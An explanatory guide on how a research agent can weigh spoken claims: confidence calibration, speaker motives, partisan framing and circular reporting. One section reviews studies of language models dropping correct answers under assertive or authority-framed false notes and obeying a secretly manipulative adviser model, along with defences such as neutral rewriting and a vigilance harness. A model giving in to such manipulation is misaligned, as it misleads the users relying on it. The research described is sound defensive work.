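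The preference for precise figures has some basis. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people made under uncertainty and found that the more precise ones tended to be more accurate. Precision also gave information about accuracy that people's stated confidence did not. But people are generally surer of their estimates than their knowledge justifies, which *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* calls overprecision. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* adds that a charlatan can use false precision to seem expert.

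An exact figure on a podcast often means that somebody once calculated it. A guest who says that 20.4 percent of new firms close in their first year has probably seen the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure, or a page that repeats it, and the agent can search for that number. Searching for the number is better than trusting it, because an exact figure can still be out of date, as Van Dyke's was. Precision can also come from converting units. A guest who heard "about 40 pounds" and says "18.1 kilograms" makes a rough estimate sound like a measurement.

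### Checking a speaker's calibration

A speaker's confidence deserves weight only as far as it has tracked accuracy in the past. The overall share of correct claims doesn't show this. An agent that has checked 40 earlier claims from each of two guests would also need to compare how often each guest was right when they sounded sure and when they sounded unsure.

| | Guest A | Guest B |
|---|---|---|
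| Stated flatly | 18 of 20 right (90%) | 27 of 36 right (75%) |
| Hedged | 12 of 20 right (60%) | 3 of 4 right (75%) |
| All claims | 30 of 40 right (75%) | 30 of 40 right (75%) |

Guests A and B are both right three quarters of the time, but only A's tone helps distinguish right claims from wrong ones. A stated 18 of 30 right claims without hedging but only 2 of 10 wrong ones, so an unhedged claim from A has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of being right. B was as likely to sound sure when wrong as when right.

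If a speaker sounds equally confident about every claim, listeners can't use that confidence to judge which claims to trust. Experiments reported in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* suggest that people partly understand this. Advisers could seem more expert by lowering their average confidence if they also varied it more from one prediction to the next, though that doesn't mean they were right.

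A few claims can change such a record substantially. If two of A's wrong answers had been among the flat claims instead of the hedged ones, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5. An agent will rarely have 40 checked claims from one guest, let alone 40 on one subject. Without a record, it should not trust a guest more for sounding sure. It can still trust the guest for other reasons, such as the guest having witnessed the events.

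A guest's hedges are harder to dismiss than their confidence, because guests gain little by sounding unsure. "I think it was a government table" probably reflects real doubt, which is a good reason to look for the table.

### How wording moves language models

A research agent runs on a language model, and confident wording affects language models too. In an October experiment, Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested whether adding a short note naming a wrong option would make one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, abandon correct answers. The experiment used 300 four-option multiple-choice exam questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening rounds.

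The note came from "another participant", the session organiser or a named professor. It read either "The answer is B" or "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure". In some versions, a persuasive false argument followed.

| Change in the note | Added error, note alone | Added error, note with false argument |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive instead of hedged | 16 points | 27 points |
| Authority instead of another participant | about 10 points | about 25 points |

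It barely mattered whether the authority was the organiser or the professor, but the effects added up. Without a note, the model got 0.9 percent of these questions wrong. A hedged note from another participant, placed after the options, raised this to 6.6 percent, and an assertive note from the organiser in the same place raised it to 49.9 percent. When Ni moved the organiser's note before the question and added the false argument, the error rate reached 90 percent.

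A note's position in the prompt had opposite effects on bare claims and arguments. When the note was a bare claim, the error rate was higher with the note after the options (21.7 percent) than in the instructions at the start of the prompt (10.9 percent). When the note included an argument, the error rate was highest with the note just before the question (67.2 percent) and lowest with it after the options (40.4 percent). A podcast transcript contains both, so an agent's designer can't make it safe just by moving it to another part of the prompt.

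EoBench, a benchmark from July 2026, covers more kinds of wording. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) made a false version of each of 3,462 facts and worded it in 19 ways, producing 65,778 statements. After each statement, they asked the model two yes-or-no questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. They counted the model as persuaded only if it answered no to the true claim and yes to the false one. They tested 18 open-weight models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and analysed 16, leaving out two that got too few of the facts right to begin with.

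Imperatives ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), a formal tone, appeals to authority and talking to the model as if to a child were among the most persuasive forms. Suppositions also ranked high, but a model that answers "yes" after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may only be accepting the premise for the sake of the question. Weak statements with words like "might", reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes..."), counterfactuals and questions were among the least persuasive.

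Statements with words like "definitely" did not differ significantly from the average. This does not necessarily conflict with Ni's result, because Ni's assertive note was just a plain statement. Removing a hedge may therefore matter more than adding emphasis.

Both experiments hedged only false claims, so neither can show whether hedging also makes true claims less persuasive. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested hedges on both true and false claims, using 14 open-weight models and about 42,000 factual questions. Adding "I am not very sure" made an opinion less persuasive whether it was right or wrong. An agent could therefore give less weight to a careful expert's correct but hedged figure than to a wrong one that a careless guest states without a hedge.

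Seo and colleagues also found that users calling themselves experts made little difference, which seems to conflict with Ni's result on authority. But a wrong answer attributed to "an expert in this area" lowered accuracy by 16 points. Models may discount users' claims about their own expertise but defer to experts cited by someone else, which is how an agent encounters a podcast guest.

Proprietary models can also defer to claimed authority. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" reversed 45 to 88 percent of correct answers in every model except Gemini. A hedged note reversed the fewest correct answers in all five open-weight models. The software around an agent should therefore never label a transcript "verified" just because it came from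 a well-known site.

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 debatable questions, each reworded in 11 ways. The models were more sycophantic when an opinion was introduced with "I believe" than when it was stated plainly, and slightly more sycophantic still when it was introduced with "I am convinced". They showed almost no sycophancy when the same content was phrased as a question.

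| Study | Models | Claims | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni | Qwen3.5-27B only | Wrong answers to questions the model knows | Other models; hedged notes that are correct |
| Du and colleagues | 16 open-weight models | False versions of known facts | True claims; combinations of features; natural speech |
| Seo and colleagues | 14 open-weight models | Right and wrong answers to trivia and science questions | Proprietary models; longer conversations |
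| Kumar and Chopra | 5 open-weight, 3 proprietary | Mostly wrong answers to trivia questions | Live search; degrees of authority in proprietary models |
| Dubois and colleagues | 3 proprietary models | Opinions on debatable questions | Checkable facts |

All five studies gave the model a short claim directly. In a real transcript, thousands of other words surround the claim, and they might weaken its influence or make it more persuasive. The models tested are also less advanced than those in use in December 2026, and Seo and colleagues found that larger models resisted wrong opinions better. Most importantly, three of the studies counted only cases where the model initially knew the right answer. Agents usually look things up because they don't know the answer, in which case some deference to a source is reasonable.

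### Rewriting the claim in neutral words

One remedy is to judge the claim before considering how the speaker sounded. Suppose an interviewer asks what share of restaurants close within five years, and a guest replies, "Trust me, I've run kitchens for thirty years, it's definitely around sixty percent. I think the trade association put that out." The agent could split this reply up as follows.

| Field | Entry |
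|---|---|
| Claim to judge | Around 60 percent of restaurants close within five years |
| Emphasis | "Trust me" and "definitely", on the figure |
| Hedge | "I think", on the source |
| Grounds | Thirty years of running kitchens; possibly a trade association figure |
| Calibration record | None |

The agent checks the first line against whatever evidence it can find. It uses the grounds to judge how much the guest is likely to know, and the hedge to decide what to look up. It ignores the emphasis here because there is no calibration record. "Around" stays in the claim because it affects which figures would make the claim true. Words like "may" and "up to" usually belong in the claim too.

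The best evidence for this comes from Dubois and colleagues, who tried turning statements into questions before the model answered. On their statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic, responses scored 1.13 without any remedy and 0.51 when the model was told not to be sycophantic. The score fell to 0.16 when the model first rephrased the statement as a question, and to −0.55 when a separate model did the rephrasing, so that the answering model saw only the question. An agent could likewise pass "Do around 60 percent of restaurants close within five years?" to a model that hasn't seen the transcript. It is an open question whether this works as well for checkable facts.

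Neutral wording may matter less when models have good evidence to check a claim against. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open-weight models claims from scientific papers along with the relevant table or figure. Rewording the claims in various styles rarely changed accuracy significantly. But a more cautious tone made every model more likely to call a claim supported, even when the evidence refuted it. For refuted claims, the average probability of a "supported" verdict rose by 2 to 9 percentage points. Some of that increase is reasonable, since "approximately 46.6 percent" is easier to satisfy than "46.6 percent".

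Rewriting can also change the claim. Four researchers compared 282 of Wu and colleagues' rewrites with the originals and judged that 81.8 percent had kept the original meaning, although they often disagreed about which ones had changed. None of the styles was a neutral rewrite of speech, so the figure is only a rough guide to the risk for an agent. Before searching, an agent should compare its neutral version with the speaker's exact words and check especially that the number, the group and the time period match.

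Even an accurate rewrite loses information. If a guest's tone tracks accuracy, as Guest A's does, an agent that has never checked the guest's earlier claims will miss a useful signal. More seriously, a model that judges the claim without good evidence relies on its own memory, which may be outdated or wrong.

In Ni's second experiment, the model often kept a wrong answer when it could see its earlier reasoning. A note giving only the right answer fixed 80.2 percent of the model's errors when that reasoning was hidden, but only 23.3 percent when it was visible. Adding a correct explanation raised the latter figure to 71.4 percent. So once an agent has judged the neutral claim, it should go back to the transcript for the guest's reasons. It must then check those reasons, because even with its own reasoning visible, the model gave up 20.5 percent of its correct answers when shown a false argument,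 compared with 1.9 percent when shown only a wrong answer.

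## Speakers' interests and partisan framing

A guest can know the subject, admit doubt where there is some, and still want the audience to believe a particular claim. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of Joan, whom people can generally trust on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". Joan knows just as much about prints when she is selling one, but she has a different reason for talking.

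Epistemic vigilance is Sperber and colleagues' term for the mental mechanisms that protect people from being misinformed by others. A reliable informant has to be competent, meaning they have real information, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it. Listeners can be vigilant toward the source or the content of the message. Vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still watch where everyone is going.

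People are bad at spotting lies, even those told by three-year-olds, according to research that Sperber and colleagues review. An agent judging a speaker's benevolence should therefore start with what the speaker stands to gain.

### Two true figures, two stories

A motive can lead a speaker to say something false, to pick only the helpful statements from a larger set of true ones, or to present a correct figure with loaded words or a convenient starting point. Sperber and colleagues note that when a true statement and a false one would work equally well, the true one may be preferable because it is easier to manage. A capable advocate may therefore say nothing false.

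Suppose a city has these burglary figures.

| Year | Burglaries | Population | Burglaries per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,000 | 800,000 | 10.0 |
| 2021 | 12,500 | 930,000 | 13.4 |
| 2024 | 9,800 | 985,000 | 9.9 |
| 2025 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 |

A mayor tells a local radio station that burglary has fallen 20 percent since its peak, while a challenger tells a podcast that it has risen 25 percent in ten years. Both claims are true, and an agent that checked either one against the police figures would confirm it.

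The mayor's figure is weak evidence of success because burglaries in 2025 were bound to be below their peak unless they set or matched a record. The challenger's ten-year period starts in a year with few burglaries, although ten years sounds like a neutral choice.

Partisan framing also occurs with real statistics. President Biden said in March 2024 that the US had added 15 million jobs in three years. That count starts in January 2021, when employment was still far below its pre-pandemic level. Counting from February 2020 gives a gain of about 5.5 million, but that figure includes job losses from before Biden took office.

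Four questions expose most of these choices.

| Question | Answer in the burglary case |
|---|---|
| Which base? | Per resident, burglary is as common as it was in 2015 |
| Which period? | Down 20 percent since 2021, up 25 percent since 2015, up 2 percent since 2024 |
| Compared with what? | If burglary in similar cities fell 35 percent after 2021, this city did badly |
| What did the speaker leave out? | Perhaps that the police stopped counting shed break-ins in 2023 |

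An agent can usually answer the question about the period by fetching the whole data series instead of just the two years the speaker mentioned. The last question is harder because the agent doesn't know what it is looking for. A good shortcut is to search for what the speaker's opponents say, since they have already looked for whatever the speaker omitted.

A speaker can choose a misleading base for a comparison without having a bad motive. In 1995 Britain's drug safety committee warned that newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk rose from about 1 woman in 7,000 to about 2 in 7,000.

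Loaded words are easier to deal with. If the challenger says "a crime wave" and the mayor says "a recovery", the agent can keep those phrases in the exact-words field of its claim record and write "a change in recorded burglaries" in the standalone claim. "Death tax" is another name for the US estate tax, and a report should use the legal name outside quotation marks. The agent should take care not to remove content along with the tone, since "illegal" can be a slur in one sentence and a checkable legal claim in another.

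### How an interest changes the evidence

If a speaker would make a claim whether or not it is true, hearing the claim is poor evidence for it. In the terms of the odds calculation, the speaker's interest moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use a model from cognitive science that shows how this works. The speaker considers what will happen if the listener acts on the remark, and values the result at

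λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain).

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The higher the value of a remark, the more likely the speaker is to make it.

Suppose a consultant on a podcast can praise some payroll software or warn against it. Good software is worth 1 to a buyer and bad software is worth −1. The consultant expects listeners to follow the advice and has a λ of 0.5. If praise has value U and a warning has value 0, let the chance of praise be 1 / (1 + e^(−3U)). Any commission is worth 2 to the consultant.

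| Remark | Chance if the software is good | Chance if it is bad | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, no commission | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.5 in favour of good |
| Praise, with commission | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.2 in favour of good |
| Warning, no commission | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 in favour of bad |
| Warning, with commission | 0.01 | 0.18 | 17 in favour of bad |

The commission makes the consultant's praise almost worthless as evidence and the warning nearly four times as strong. An agent that started out undecided would put the probability that the software is good at 0.55 after the paid praise, and the probability that it is bad at 0.94 after the warning. A purely selfish consultant would be equally likely to praise good and bad software, so the likelihood ratio for praise would be exactly 1.

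This model assumes that speakers expect listeners to take their remarks at face value. A speaker who expects suspicion may offer a small criticism to make the rest more believable, such as "The colours are ugly, but it has never missed a payday." That criticism does the consultant no harm, so it deserves no extra credibility. The agent also has to identify the speaker's interest correctly. For example, a new chief executive who says that the accounts were a mess on arrival benefits from this seemingly damaging admission, because the blame falls on someone else and any later improvement looks better.

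### What a speaker's silence reveals

Economists have argued that selective speakers can't fool a sufficiently suspicious listener. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the customer buys more. The salesman may withhold any of the data but can't misreport it. In equilibrium, the customer learns everything relevant.

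Suppose each product has a test score from 1 to 10, with each score equally common, and customers know that every seller has the score. If customers assumed that silent sellers had the average score of 5.5, sellers with a 6 or more would publish theirs. The silent sellers would then have scores from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 would publish too. This continues until only sellers with a 1 are silent, and customers can infer that a silent seller has a 1.

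Milgrom's proof is more general. A salesman who can always disclose everything will never choose a report that leaves the customer with a lower opinion of the product than full disclosure would. But a customer who allows for the salesman's motives is right on average, so the customer's opinion can't be higher on average than it would be under full disclosure. The report must therefore leave the customer with the same opinion as the full data would.

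The argument holds only if the salesman can't lie, communication is free, and the customer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Podcasts usually meet none of these conditions. Guests can misstate figures, airtime is short, and the audience doesn't know which figures a guest has. If an episode never mentions a product's failure rate, the guest may not know it, the host may not have asked, or an editor may have cut the answer.

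Apple used to report how many iPhones it sold each quarter. In November 2018 it announced that it would stop, although it still had the figures. Apple said that unit sales had become a poor guide to the strength of its business. That may have been true, but in the next quarter its iPhone revenue fell 15 percent from a year earlier.

Milgrom also considers a customer who can take in only a limited number of facts, which is closer to an interview. The salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the customer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. Suppose a guest has ten facts, with favourability scores spread at random between 0 and 100, and has time to mention three. The best three will average about 82, although all ten average 50. If the third-best fact scores 73, a listener who reasons like Milgrom's customer will expect the seven unmentioned facts to average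 about 36.

In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

An agent can draw an inference from a speaker's silence about a figure when it has good reason to think that the speaker has the figure and could easily have given it. Even then, the silence is mainly a reason to look for the figure elsewhere. For example, an agent can accurately report that a company no longer publishes unit sales, but it needs separate evidence to claim that the company is hiding a fall in sales.

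### Dismissing a claim because of who makes it

The commission in the payroll example lowered the likelihood ratio from 4.5 to 1.2, which is still above 1, so a seller's praise is no reason to think a product is bad. The ratio would fall below 1 only if the seller were more likely to praise bad software than good software, and a motive to sell doesn't imply that.

In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent US physicians summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funder, and 269 physicians responded. When a summary named a drug company as the funder rather than the National Institutes of Health, the physicians rated the trial as less rigorous and were about half as willing to prescribe the drug. Even these trained readers discounted well-designed trials about as much as poor ones.

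Some discount is reasonable, since company-funded trials favour the company's product more often than other trials do. But good design gives a funder less room to influence the result, so the discount should have been smaller for the better-designed trials. An agent makes the same mistake if it dismisses a guest's claim because the guest works in the industry, without looking at the data behind the claim.

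Vigilance towards content helps here. Sperber and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which a speaker sets out premises and draws a conclusion, expecting the premises to persuade the listener whether or not the listener trusts the speaker. If the mayor publishes the full burglary table, an agent that has reason to trust the police counts can work out the trend without judging the mayor's honesty. Interested parties also tend to have the best access to information. Only the police know the burglary count until they release it, and an insolvency adviser has probably seen more failing firms than a neutral academic.

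### Whether language models notice motives

Wu and colleagues tested how vigilant language models are in three experiments. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated differences in the numbers of coloured dots in noisy pictures. They then saw another player's number, either as deliberate advice or as an answer they had "spied". Like people, both models moved their estimates further towards a spied answer, which nobody had intended to influence them, than towards advice.

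In the second experiment, ten models read short scenarios about finance, real estate and medicine. Four speakers of varying closeness to the listener, such as a stranger and a friend, each recommended an option under four possible incentives. The researchers asked each model how much it trusted the speakers, how attractive the incentives were and how good the recommended option was. They then compared its answers about the option with what the speaker model predicts from its answers about trust and incentives. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for three other large models. It was lower for the reasoning models, at about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

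The third experiment used transcripts of 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube, with the product names removed. The correlations for the three models tested fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but the highest was only 0.31. With that instruction, the models generally did better on the shortest quarter of the transcripts than on the longest, which suggests that an agent may have difficulty with a three-hour podcast.

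The drop probably exaggerates how much worse the models became. All 300 segments were paid promotions, so the incentives may have varied less than in the invented scenarios, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. The researchers also asked each question once instead of averaging many answers. The correlations measure consistency with the model's own view of the speaker, so a high correlation wouldn't show that the model had judged the product correctly. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

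*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The study first appeared in February, and these results come from its October revision. Six models worked on 24 tasks, which involved finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best listing without falling for a scam, and picking the code change that fixed a security hole. Another model advised them, with secret instructions to help or to harm.

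Harmful advice lowered the models' success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. When the researchers had the models rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the average rating was −0.47 for harmful advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The models' ratings distinguished good advice from bad, but their actions often didn't match those ratings.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a reminder that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. The second, which they call a vigilance harness, splits the decision into separate queries. One query extracts the advised action, another rates that action with the adviser's words removed, and a third chooses an action without any advice. A formula then weighs the adviser's estimated usefulness against the agent's own ability. The changes from unadvised performance were as follows.

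| Remedy | Harmful adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | −40.6 points | +19.9 points |
| Reminder | −22.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Vigilance harness | −4.2 points | +2.7 points |

By these figures, the harness keeps about a seventh of the benefit of good advice, although Robinson and colleagues write that it largely keeps the benefit. The low share follows from the formula for an adviser's usefulness score. In a task with a single decision, the score starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.5 + v²/4 if the advised action gets a positive rating v. The harness protects the agent mostly by making it ignore advisers, because an agent that solves 70 percent of tasks alone will override its own choice only if the score exceeds 0.7, which requires a v of about 0.9 or more.

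Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested in October whether models can tell good challenges from bad ones or just differ in how easily they give in. They challenged seven models on questions that each model had consistently answered correctly or consistently answered wrongly. The user pushed a wrong answer in the first case and the right answer in the second. If H is the share of right challenges that a model accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, then its discrimination is

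d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that accepts 84 percent of right challenges and 50 percent of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1. So does a model that accepts 50 percent and 16 percent. The second model gives in less often but is no better at telling correction from manipulation.

Two GPT-6 models had d′ values between 1.5 and 1.8 and accepted at most 25 percent of wrong challenges. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B accepted at least 96 percent of challenges, whether the user was right or wrong.

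Some challenges named a textbook without giving any of its contents. These citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in and made four worse at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones should have done better. Podcast guests often cite evidence in the same way ("There's a Harvard study on this"), and an agent should give such a citation little weight until it has found the study.

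Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only for an argument or fact that survived re-examination. When the user claimed authority, this instruction cut Llama's acceptance of wrong challenges from 97 to 11 percent, but also cut its acceptance of right ones from 99 to 38 percent. Only Llama got better at telling right challenges from wrong ones, partly because it had been accepting almost all of them. A research agent can look things up, which the models in this experiment couldn't do, and that should help more than an instruction to be suspicious.

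### Whether credibility ratings are partisan

An agent that doesn't know a speaker may rely on a credibility rating for the outlet. Critics object that the raters have political views too. In the US, Republican politicians have accused NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, of marking down conservative outlets. The same objection applies to findings that depend on fact-checkers' choices, such as the partisan split in the Brookings podcast data.

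In 2023 Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found generally high correlations between them. This agreement doesn't rule out bias in the ratings, because experts with similar politics could share a bias.

Ratings by politically mixed panels are a better test. In 2019 Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. In 2024 Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users and found that conservatives had shared more links to low-quality sites. The finding also held when the quality ratings came from a balanced panel, or from Republicans alone.

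These results make it unlikely that raters' politics explain the whole gap between high-rated and low-rated sites. They are weaker evidence about smaller differences, because a correlation across 60 sites ranging from national newspapers to fabricated news can be very high even if the raters compare two serious newspapers unfairly. Members of the public may also distrust a site just because they haven't heard of it.

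There is better evidence that language models favour some outlets. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that right-leaning outlets made up at most 1.2 percent of the news sources cited by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models, and left-leaning outlets 14.5 to 26.3 percent. Most of the rest were centrist. About 90 to 96 percent of the cited sources counted as high quality. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) gave models a list of ten outlets to use for fact-checks. ChatGPT and Claude favoured the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN and seldom cited Fox News or the New York Post. The pattern was less clear for Gemini, which almost always cited sources outside the list.

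These counts don't show whether the models prefer reliable outlets, familiar names or a political side. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined the question using news articles from 2024 labelled as left- or right-leaning. They attribute the bias in models' citations more to the outlet than to what the article says, and warn that particular outlets could gain disproportionate influence over what people see. Preferring an outlet for its name would be a fault even if the outlet were excellent, because the agent would be choosing an article without properly judging it.

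Differences in access may also skew which sources models cite, even if the models have no political preference. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that campaigns on national security, argues that models often send readers to foreign state media because those sites are free, while major Western outlets have paywalls and block AI companies' crawlers.

Asking a model to label an article's politics doesn't solve the problem. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) reports that its model tended to associate climate change with Democrats and immigration with Republicans, whatever the article argued. The labels were more informative for comparing articles about the same event. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) tested which politically slanted articles models preferred, and acknowledges that a preference for one side's articles could mean either that the model is biased or that those articles are less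 biased.

The broad division between reliable and unreliable outlets holds up when people from both parties do the rating, as defenders of ratings argue. But critics are right that agreement among experts can't rule out a shared bias, and that a model may neglect good conservative sources for reasons unrelated to quality. An agent can reasonably treat a very low rating as a reason to seek other evidence, but a small difference in ratings between two established outlets shouldn't decide a disputed claim. Ratings also apply to outlets rather than individual speakers, and the same podcast may interview a careful epidemiologist one week and a supplement seller the next.

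## Corroboration and repetition

An agent that can't fully trust a speaker will look for somebody else who makes the same claim. The second source corroborates the claim only if it did not get it from the first. Ten podcasts may repeat a figure because their guests all read the same news story, in which case the agent has only one source for it.

### Three speakers, or one speaker three times

In the earlier example, the logistics consultant's story about the scrapped warehouse robots had a prior probability of 0.2, and the consultant had a 0.6 chance of telling it if it was true and a 0.2 chance if it was false. Suppose guests on two other shows tell the same story, and the same chances apply to each of them.

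If all three found out separately, the probability that they all tell the story is 0.6³ = 0.216 if it is true and 0.2³ = 0.008 if it is false. The joint likelihood ratio is 0.216 ÷ 0.008 = 27, so by Bayes' rule the posterior odds are 0.25 × 27 = 6.75, a probability of 6.75 ÷ 7.75, or about 0.87.

If the other two heard the story from the consultant and would have repeated it whether or not it was true, their accounts add no evidence. The chance of hearing the story three times is then the chance that the consultant tells it, so the ratio stays at 3 and the probability at about 0.43.

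Usually the agent doesn't know which of these happened. With an even chance of copying, it has to average the two cases before dividing:

- if the story is true, 0.5 × 0.216 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.408
- if the story is false, 0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.104

The ratio is 0.408 ÷ 0.104, or about 3.9. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 3.9 = 0.98, so the probability is just under 0.5.

| Chance that the other two copied | Joint ratio | Posterior |
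|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 0.87 |
| 5 percent | 13.4 | 0.77 |
| 50 percent | 3.9 | 0.495 |
| 100 percent | 3 | 0.43 |

An even chance of copying weakens the evidence from three people's agreement nearly as much as certain copying does, because three people seldom pick up the same false story separately but can easily repeat one person's mistake. Even a 5 percent chance of copying halves the ratio.

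More speakers don't help much when they may have copied the story. If all ten guests tell it, with an even chance that nine of them copied, the ratio is only about 3.03. Ten independent mentions would be very unlikely even if the story were true (0.6¹⁰ is about 0.6 percent), so that much agreement mostly suggests copying.

This calculation assumes that either every source copied or none did. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) discusses a discount for sources that partly overlap. If each pair of m sources has a correlation of ρ, together they count as m ÷ (1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent sources. With ρ at 0.5, three sources count as 1.5 and ten as about 1.8, and the total never exceeds 2 however many are added. The formula is exact for numerical estimates whose errors are normally distributed with equal spread and equal correlation, so it fits measurements better than rumours.

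### How one interview became a statistic

Circular reporting happens when a claim seems to have several independent sources but really has one. One well-documented case began in February 2023, when John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters in an interview that an exchange with a large language model likely cost ten times more than a keyword search. The story, which was about money, ran in Inquirer Business as *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023). VOA Africa's version adds that fine-tuning would help "reduce the expense quickly".

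In *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, published that October, de Vries (2023) used the remark as evidence about electricity use. Google had said in 2009 that a search took 0.3 watt-hours (Wh), so ten times as much would be about 3 Wh. De Vries noted that this agreed with the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that ChatGPT used 564 megawatt-hours a day to answer 195 million requests, or 2.9 Wh each.

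*Powering Intelligence* (2024), by EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, then gave 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT request and 0.3 Wh for a Google search. The Star's *Power grab* (2024) credited the tenfold difference to reports by Goldman Sachs and EPRI. AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) credited it to the International Energy Agency, and Trindade Pereira (2025), writing for Euronews, credited it to EPRI again. A reader of all four could easily think that a bank, a research institute and an international agency had each measured the difference.

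*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traced the 3 Wh figure to Hennessy. It also found that 53 of 100 news articles from a Google News search for "ChatGPT energy consumption" gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison. The paper objects that Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI and that the search figure was 16 years old. The first objection is fair against anyone who applies the remark to ChatGPT, but Hennessy was talking about language models in general, and Alphabet was building one.

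The figure also had an origin besides Hennessy's remark, since the "2.9" in later reports matches the SemiAnalysis estimate. De Vries cited a third figure, about 4 Wh per request, from energy data for an open model called BLOOM. The 2023 paper therefore contained some corroboration, but the later news articles added none.

### Signs of a common origin

An odd rounding can identify a number's source. Multiplying Google's 0.3 Wh by ten gives 3 Wh, so an article that reports 2.9 Wh probably got the number, directly or indirectly, from SemiAnalysis.

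A shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer. Suppose two guests each misremember a percentage one time in ten, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over 99 values. If one copied the other, they are only slightly more likely to both give the right figure than if they answered independently (0.9 against 0.81), but about 990 times more likely to give the same wrong figure (0.1 against 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 99). The evidence is much weaker when the mistake is a common one, such as saying "half".

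Identical wording is the easiest sign of copying to search for. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used software to search 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9 percent to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because many of the copies' partners were not in the sample. With an AI assistant's help, they labelled 150 linked pairs, of which 52 were news-agency stories, 40 were articles shared between papers with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated material and 8 were press releases. Another 27 were false matches, mostly boilerplate such as login pages.

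Different wording is very weak evidence that two accounts are independent, though. The same software caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. A second test checked names, numbers and quotations, and flagged an article if fewer than 40 percent of these were new. It caught 91 percent of the reworded articles and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 11 of 63 articles in which journalists had reworked shared material, typically by adding new details. Podcast guests are more like those journalists, because they retell what they have read in their own words and add an anecdote. An agent should therefore expect to miss a lot of copying in speech.

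Dates can rule out a claim's supposed origin. *Is Your Attention Span Shorter Than a Goldfish's?*, a BBC article, examines the claim that the average attention span fell from twelve seconds in 2000 to eight, one second less than a goldfish's. It names Time, the New York Times and a Harvard academic on US radio among those who made the claim, and traces them all to a 2015 report by Microsoft Canada. But the academic can't have got it from that report, because Ceros' *Timeline of the goldfish myth* dates the radio interview to February 2014, fifteen months earlier. The academic's numbers match those on a website called Statistic Brain, which Microsoft cited.

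### Tracing a figure back

An agent can trace a figure in five steps.

1. Write down the figure, its unit and its date as each source gives them, and whom each source credits.
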